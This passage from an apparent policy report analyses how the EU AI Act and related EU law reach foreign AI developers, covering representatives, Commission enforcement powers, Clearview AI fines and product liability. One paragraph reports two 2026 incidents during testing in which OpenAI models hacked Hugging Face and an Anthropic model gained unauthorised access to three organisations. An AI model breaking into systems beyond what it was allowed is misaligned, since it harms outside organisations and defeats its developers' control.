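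Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. No large Chinese developer had signed at that point. The code therefore covered most of the leading American developers but not the makers of many of the most capable open-weight models, which companies everywhere can download.

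Signing does not oblige a company to follow the safety chapter outside the EU. Much of the chapter still affects other markets if the company serves the same model worldwide, and no large signatory is known to keep a less safe model for use elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might indicate which norms would shape expectations for advanced AI worldwide.

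It is much harder to show that the code caused any of this. By mid-2024, more than a year before the code, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks that tied tests and safeguards to a model's capabilities, regardless of country. California's SB 53 now requires such frameworks too. A developer that tests every model worldwide in 2026 could be following the EU code, California law or its own earlier policy.

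These rules overlap, but neither set includes all of the other's requirements. California requires reports on internal use of models, which the code may not require, and the EU requires documentation for downstream providers, which California does not. Frankenreiter points out that in such cases the strictest standard is a combination of all the laws. A developer that wants a single procedure would combine the two, and an American legislator could influence tests in Europe as easily as a European legislator could influence tests in the United States.

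### Features that reach Europe late

If companies applied the strictest rule everywhere, they would rarely need to hold products back from Europe. They do so fairly often:

- OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024, but in the EU and the UK only at the end of February 2025.
- Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, about a year and a half after the American launch and initially without image features. It had paused the project in 2024 after the Irish data protection authority raised concerns.
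- OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on websites, in July 2025 without the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and added them later.
- Apple held back live translation through its AirPods from EU users in September 2025, and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. It released the feature there later that year.

The licence for Llama 4 and Microsoft's settings for Claude in Copilot, both discussed earlier, also treat Europeans differently.

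These cases are weak evidence about AI safety law. Apple's dispute was about competition and Meta's was about personal data. The AI Act cannot have directly caused Sora's delay in the UK or ChatGPT agent's in Switzerland, because neither country is in the EU. A company may also blame a law for a delay it needed anyway, for example to translate a product or add servers.

They do show that a company can separate markets quickly and will accept a few months without European customers. That weakens the condition about market size. A developer can avoid a rule's worldwide effect without abandoning Europe by releasing elsewhere first and doing the European work afterwards. If that work uncovers a fault, customers in other countries will already have been using the faulty product.

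Delaying a European launch can still help people outside Europe if the developer fixes the shared model before that launch, but they get the fix later than if the developer had tested the model before its first release.

### One AI policy for a whole corporate group

A multinational can also extend a rule by adopting one policy for all its subsidiaries. Suppose the French bank requires every company in its group to have staff review refused loans and to use only AI systems that head office has tested. Because the bank appointed the Brazilian subsidiary's directors, they adopt the policy and add it to the staff's instructions. Loan officers in São Paulo then review refusals, even though neither a contract with the German firm nor Brazilian AI law requires this.

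The AI Act leaves companies to organise this internal work. Passador (2025), in *The EU AI Act's Silent Impact on Corporate Roles*, observes that the Act specifies what a company must do but not who inside it must do it, as if a company were a single actor. In practice, the work falls to compliance officers, company lawyers and board secretaries, who may disagree or each assume that another has done it. In a corporate group, they also work for different companies and under different laws.

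No published survey seems to measure how faithfully subsidiaries apply a group's AI policy. The closest evidence comes from privacy. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis suggest that having an office in the EU matters because in-house lawyers talk to each other. Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law that the American arm takes the GDPR more seriously when its European colleagues stress its importance. This explanation also fits Frankenreiter's finding that the share of European customers made little difference, since customers take no part in a company's internal discussions. But it is still a hypothesis, because firms with European offices may simply be larger or more careful. WhatsApp's separate policies also show that common ownership does not guarantee a common policy.

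If the hypothesis is right, the US developer's Irish subsidiary could have more influence than its legal duties alone would give it. Its lawyers would learn what the AI Act requires and could persuade their US colleagues to write one incident procedure for all customers.

A group-wide policy has three weaknesses in protecting people. Head office can withdraw it at any time, as Airbnb withdrew its worldwide right to erasure, and a loan applicant in São Paulo usually has no right to enforce it. It may also fit local conditions badly, because a credit scorer that head office tested on French bank statements may misread Brazilian ones. Finally, if head office chooses the system and decides how to use it, the bank can become the deployer in São Paulo. Its lawyers could therefore advise it to leave those decisions to the subsidiary, which could then choose a worse system. The bank would probably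 avoid most of the risk of becoming the deployer if its policy set minimum protections without choosing the system.

### Laws that borrow from the AI Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, adopted some EU ideas and rejected others. Like the EU's AI Act, it has a class of sensitive uses, called "high-impact", that includes loan screening. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks.

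But Korea did not copy the EU's list of banned practices, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A foreign developer is unlikely to redesign a product to avoid such a small fine, although it might do so to keep Korean customers or the regulator's goodwill. Japan went further with a 2025 law that promotes AI and contains no penalties.

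Schwab and colleagues compared AI rules in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Binding duties usually fall on companies that use or sell AI, such as the Brazilian subsidiary, rather than on the US developer.

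Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a limited Brussels effect before the Act became law. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* later found few imitators of the Act. It named Peru, which has two AI laws, and Canada and Brazil, which were drafting similar ones. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and Schwab and colleagues still described Brazil as legislating in 2026.

A government may have good reasons not to copy the Act. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) summarises the criticism that EU-style rules may not suit the societies, economies or enforcement capacity of poorer countries. The comparison of web tracking in Brazil and Europe supports the point about enforcement. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts the Brussels effect with a more cooperative view, in which the Act is one approach among several and regulators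 learn from one another. Korea's mixture fits that view better than the idea of a worldwide EU standard.

### What the EU's own delays change

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but its duties for model providers already apply, so companies still have an incentive to build one safe model for all markets. The postponement mainly affects the rules that companies could most easily have confined to Europe, such as those on staff reviews and paperwork for a particular product.

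The EU probably lost more influence over other legislatures because of the delays. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who argues that repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement have made the Act a weaker example. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* described American pressure for lighter rules while European leaders were calling for a pause. Korea's duties for high-impact AI now apply almost two years before the EU rules they resemble, so a government that wants to see how such rules work in practice has to look to Korea.

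Market size may also matter less in future. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *The GDPR and International Trade* (2025) gives the EU's declining share of the world economy as one reason to revise the GDPR. A smaller share makes it easier for companies to launch in Europe last.

Before the postponement, the French bank had to prepare for the AI Act's rules on credit scoring by August 2026, and might have introduced the same procedures in São Paulo with little extra planning. Now it can leave both until December 2027.

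## Enforcement and liability across borders

A company that follows a foreign rule voluntarily can stop at any time. If the rule is binding, it can still be hard to enforce, because officials must obtain documents or collect money from a company in another country. People the company has injured face the same difficulty and have less money for lawyers.

### A representative inside the Union

The AI Act makes foreign model developers appoint someone whom European officials can reach. A provider of a general-purpose AI model from outside the EU needs an authorised representative in the Union before it puts the model on the market there. Under Article 54, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes in full, the representative has to:

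- check that the provider has written its technical documentation and met its other duties as a model provider;
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years;
- give the AI Office, on a reasoned request, the information it needs to judge whether the provider complies;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action on the model, including when the model runs inside another company's product.

The documentation for a model with systemic risk must include evaluation results, so officials could get some test results from an address in Dublin. British investigators got less from KBR's American parent. But the documentation would contain the test that revealed the fault with freelancers' incomes only if the developer had included it.

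A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. A model provider's representative that does not do this seems to risk no fine of its own, because the Act's article on fines for general-purpose models mentions only providers. Friedl (2025) points out that authorities can fine representatives as well as providers, but the penalty clause he cites covers representatives of high-risk system providers, whose duties start in December 2027.

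The EU regulation on terrorist content online is stricter than the AI Act on representatives' liability. It lets authorities hold a hosting company's representative liable for violations, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2022). The GDPR is closer to the AI Act. In *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021), the English High Court held that people could not sue a GDPR representative for breaches by the foreign company it represented.

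Developers can hire a representative cheaply. Prighter advertises a package for 2,040 euros a year that includes an automated compliance check. For that price a firm can confirm that documents exist, but it can hardly judge whether a developer tested a frontier model properly. The developer in the chain could instead appoint its Irish subsidiary, which knows more about the model. But the parent chooses the subsidiary's directors, who are unlikely to report the parent to the AI Office.

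Outsiders usually cannot tell who has appointed a representative, because there seems to be no public register. The Commission's template for training-data summaries has a field for the representative's name, but by August 2026 many developers had published only summaries with little detail or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

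*The Public Summary of Training Content for the GLM-5 Family* (Jingsheng Hengxing Technology, 2026) covers the open-weight models of the Chinese developer Z.ai. The provider it names has the legal form of a Singapore company. The representative field contains "N/A", and the company has not signed the EU's code of practice.

That may be lawful, because Article 54 exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk, and Z.ai released GLM-5 under an MIT licence. The model has about 40 billion active parameters, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the Act's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. Further training also counts towards the threshold, so a later version such as GLM-5.3 could exceed it and need a representative.

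### What the Commission can do to a developer abroad

The Commission can also act against the developer directly. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, require fixes and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. In serious cases it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) describes a regulation, in force since 10 August, that supplies the procedural details. Evaluators can get access to the model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, and to everything the developer's own staff can see. The Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators looked at. In an emergency it can keep a model off the market before it opens a case. A provider gets at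 least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years after a breach to impose a fine.

The European Commission can penalize a US developer without sending an official to the United States. It can fine a developer just for refusing a request or blocking an evaluation, as a Sidley Austin lawyer explained in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If the developer doesn't pay, the Commission can still threaten its sales in Europe. That threat is strong against a company with thousands of European customers but weak against one that has already published its model weights.

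The German firm can also start the process. The AI Office has opened a channel for downstream providers to report suspected breaches by the developer of the model they use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If the firm learned that the developer had known about the fault and left it out of the documentation, it could report this even without a contract with the developer. If the Commission opened a case because of the complaint, it would have to hear the firm before closing the case.

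### The first requests, and two incidents during testing

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", but it used its formal powers within weeks. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, which has an interest in developers taking the rules seriously. The requests to the most advanced developers covered security, outside evaluators' access and monitoring of models in use. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a first request gets another, and then risks a fine.

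In two harder cases, both from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both developers voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

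On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has not fined any model provider in the four months since it gained its powers.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers either incident because both happened during testing, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. However, Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Commission would have a much better case if the escaped model was already on sale. If it was an unreleased prototype, the Commission would have to argue that the exemption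 does not protect a developer whose experiment harms outsiders, and a court might well disagree.

Staffing also limits enforcement. The AI Office had more than 125 people in 2025, but many of them promote AI rather than supervise it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit for the most capable models as small and cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. Uuk summarises an open letter that criticises the most demanding duties for relying on what developers declare about themselves and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

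National authorities, which will supervise the German firm's scorer, are also behind schedule. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. President Trump has also put pressure on the EU, threatening substantial tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law.

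### Clearview AI: fines on a company with nothing in Europe

Clearview AI is an American company with no assets and few customers to lose in Europe. It collected tens of billions of face images from the internet and sells police and security agencies a service that finds matches for a photograph. Data protection authorities have repeatedly fined it for breaking the GDPR.

| Country | Year | Fine |
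|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20m |
| Greece | 2022 | €20m |
| France | 2022 | €20m |
| France, for ignoring the first decision | 2023 | €5.2m |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5m |

Clearview's fines in Europe total 95.7 million euros, and the company does not appear to have paid any of them. It argued that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. It was largely right about enforcement, because American courts generally do not collect another country's fines. However, most US states will enforce a foreign judgment that compensates a victim, if the foreign court had jurisdiction and the procedure was fair. A private claim can therefore be easier to enforce in the United States than a regulator's fine.

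Authorities that cannot enforce against a foreign company have looked for others they can reach. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about 250,000 euros in 2021 for using Clearview AI, and the Dutch authority announced that it would examine whether the company's directors were personally liable. The Swedish approach would also apply to AI supply chains, since a supervisor that cannot reach a developer can usually reach a business that uses its model, such as a bank.

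Clearview did contest a £7.5 million fine that the UK's privacy regulator imposed in May 2022. A tribunal set the fine aside in October 2023, finding that Clearview's work fell within the geographic reach of UK law but outside its subject matter, as the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025) explains. Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and government agencies.

In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that result in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*. It held that serving foreign governments did not put a private company outside the law, and that "behavioural monitoring" can include automated collection and sorting of data that somebody may use later. Most important for suppliers, it held that the law covers a foreign company whose processing is "related to" monitoring by someone else, so Clearview could not avoid the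 law on the ground that its customers did the monitoring.

The case went back to the first tribunal for a decision on whether Clearview had broken the law. In December 2025 Clearview got permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). By then the regulator had spent three and a half years establishing that it could bring the case.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

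The EU's revised Product Liability Directive often gives an injured person a defendant nearby, which makes a claim easier to pursue. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim has to prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive expressly covers software, whose status as a product was unclear under the 1985 directive it replaces, and its recitals mention AI systems and online services.

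The directive does not cover the error in freelancers' income estimates, because a refused loan is a purely financial loss. It compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. A freelancer in France could claim compensation from the bank under the GDPR, because a wrong income estimate is inaccurate personal data, but would have to prove the loss. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

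A freelancer in São Paulo may have a simpler claim. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held in 2014 that companies involved in a credit score are jointly liable, without proof of fault, for non-financial harm when a lender wrongly refuses credit because of incorrect data. The Brazilian subsidiary could argue that the bank statements were correct and only the estimate was wrong, but that distinction seems weak because the freelancer was refused the loan either way.

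To illustrate the directive, suppose the German firm uses the same model in an app that reads food labels and suggests insulin doses. The French bank, which also sells health insurance, offers the app to its policyholders under its own brand. The model reads 6 grams of carbohydrate as 60, and a policyholder in Lyon injects far too much insulin. Her losses total 400,000 euros.

| Company | Role under the directive | When it is liable |
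|---|---|---|
| French bank | Manufacturer, because the app carries its brand | If the app is defective |
| German firm | Manufacturer of the app | If the app is defective |
| US developer | Maker of a component, the model | If a defect in the model made the app defective |
| Irish subsidiary | Importer of the model, or the developer's representative | If the model is defective |
| US cloud company | Perhaps also a component maker | Only if its own service was defective |

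The directive differs most from the AI Act in its treatment of the Irish subsidiary. The Act covers importers of AI systems but not of models, whereas the directive makes the importer and the authorised representative liable when the manufacturer is outside the Union. The directive defines a representative so broadly that a firm charging 2,040 euros a year to act as one under Article 54 of the AI Act might be liable for a defective model, so such firms would do well to buy insurance.

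The developer has a reasonable defence, because a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. It would argue that no sensible app should turn one reading of a label into a dose without asking the user to confirm it. Each liable company owes the policyholder the full amount, so she can sue the bank in France without resolving that dispute and leave the companies to argue over their shares.

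The bank also cannot rely on its terms of use, because the directive forbids contracts from limiting or excluding liability towards the injured person. Without that rule, apps would ask users to accept an exclusion along with the privacy policy, and users would soon lose the right to compensation.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it also becomes its manufacturer. If a clinic connected the app to an insulin pump so that the pump delivered doses automatically, and gave this version to patients, the clinic would probably be liable for it. Developers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside any commercial activity, but the German firm remains liable for an app that contains such software.

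### Who pays in the end

A company that has compensated the victim can recover from the other liable companies under national law. The liability caps in contracts between businesses normally still apply to these claims. With the caps used earlier, the bank could recover its 400,000 euros from the German firm, whose cap is 500,000. The German firm could recover only 80,000 from the Irish subsidiary and would bear the other 320,000.

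The German firm might do better by claiming directly against the developer, with which it has no contract and therefore no liability cap. But vendors' terms often extend their caps to affiliates, so the firm should check that clause before signing. If the firm went bankrupt, the bank would also have reason to claim directly against the developer.

When test results are kept abroad, the directive also shifts the disadvantage from the victim to the defendant. Once a victim has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer could still leave its records in California, but it would probably lose the case. The rule is weaker when the victim sues only the bank, which cannot disclose tests it has never seen. The victim may need to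 add the developer as a defendant to get the results.

Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and some will be late. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so in a late country the policyholder's claim would rest on the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also be able to claim against the state for losses caused by the delay. An app already on the market before that date stays under the old rules, although a substantial modification would probably make it a new product.

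### When a court holds the parent liable

The directive does not make a company liable merely because it owns the manufacturer. If the defendant is a subsidiary with little money, the victim has to show that the parent did something wrong itself.

In *Bestfoods*, the American case about a polluted chemical plant, the Supreme Court's test was whether the parent ran the plant itself. Directors who sit on both boards normally act for the subsidiary when they make its decisions. However, one manager at the parent, CPC, held no position at the subsidiary but had played a prominent part in its dealings over pollution, and the Court sent the case back for a closer look at his role. In an AI group, the equivalent would be a safety manager at the US parent who decided which tests the Irish subsidiary ran on its own product.

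In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers sued a mining company and its British parent, Vedanta, alleging that the company's copper mine had poisoned their water. The UK Supreme Court let the case proceed in England, explaining that a parent's duty of care depends on how far it took over, supervised or advised on the activity that caused the harm. A parent that publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries may be liable for failing to do so. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

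*Okpabi v Shell* (2021) concerned oil leaks in the Niger Delta. The Court of Appeal had thought that group-wide policies alone could not make a parent company responsible. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the claim was arguable. It reasoned that a faulty policy can harm people when a subsidiary follows it, and that formal control over the subsidiary matters less than who actually managed the activity. The court decided only that the claim could go ahead, not whether the parent company had caused the pollution.

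If the French bank's head office picked the German scorer, set the cut-off and told São Paulo not to override it, an English court would have plenty of evidence that the bank had taken over that decision. A French court would apply its own rules. It is also harder to claim for a refused loan than for poisoned water, because English negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss. The cases would help a claimant more if the group's product had injured someone, as the insulin app did.

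### Does this reward parents who stay out?

If a parent company becomes liable by getting involved in its subsidiaries' safety work, its lawyers may advise it to stay out. A parent with a good safety team would then not let that team help its subsidiaries.

To see when that advice makes sense, suppose a subsidiary's product has a 4% chance of causing 50 million euros in harm if the parent stays out of safety work, and a 1% chance if the parent helps. If harm occurs after the parent has helped, there is a 50% chance that a court finds the parent careless and makes it pay for all the harm. In any other case where harm occurs, the parent loses only what the subsidiary owns.

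| | Subsidiary with €5m in assets | Subsidiary with €50m in assets |
|---|---|---|
| Parent stays out | 4% × €5m = €200,000 | 4% × €50m = €2m |
| Parent helps | 0.5% × €50m + 0.5% × €5m = €275,000 | 1% × €50m = €500,000 |

If the subsidiary is rich, the parent saves money by helping with safety, because staying out would not protect the subsidiary's assets. But the parent of a subsidiary with few assets saves 75,000 euros by staying out, plus the cost of the safety team, while the expected harm to others rises by 1.5 million euros. The objection therefore holds for groups that put risky work in companies with little money.

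Under *Vedanta*, a parent company that advertises group-wide safety standards but never applies them may still be liable for harm its subsidiaries cause. A parent could reduce this risk by publishing no standards, but customers and investors want to hear about them. It could also weaken its public statements, which is easier than fixing safety at a neglected subsidiary.

Legislators can do more, because they can require the parent to act. The EU's due diligence directive will do this for the largest companies from 2029, though it no longer includes an EU-wide right for victims to sue. A simpler measure for AI would require any company that sells a high-risk system to hold insurance or capital in proportion to the harm the system could cause. In the example, a subsidiary with cover for the full 50 million euros would pay higher premiums if its parent did not help with safety, so the parent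 would have a financial reason to send its safety team.
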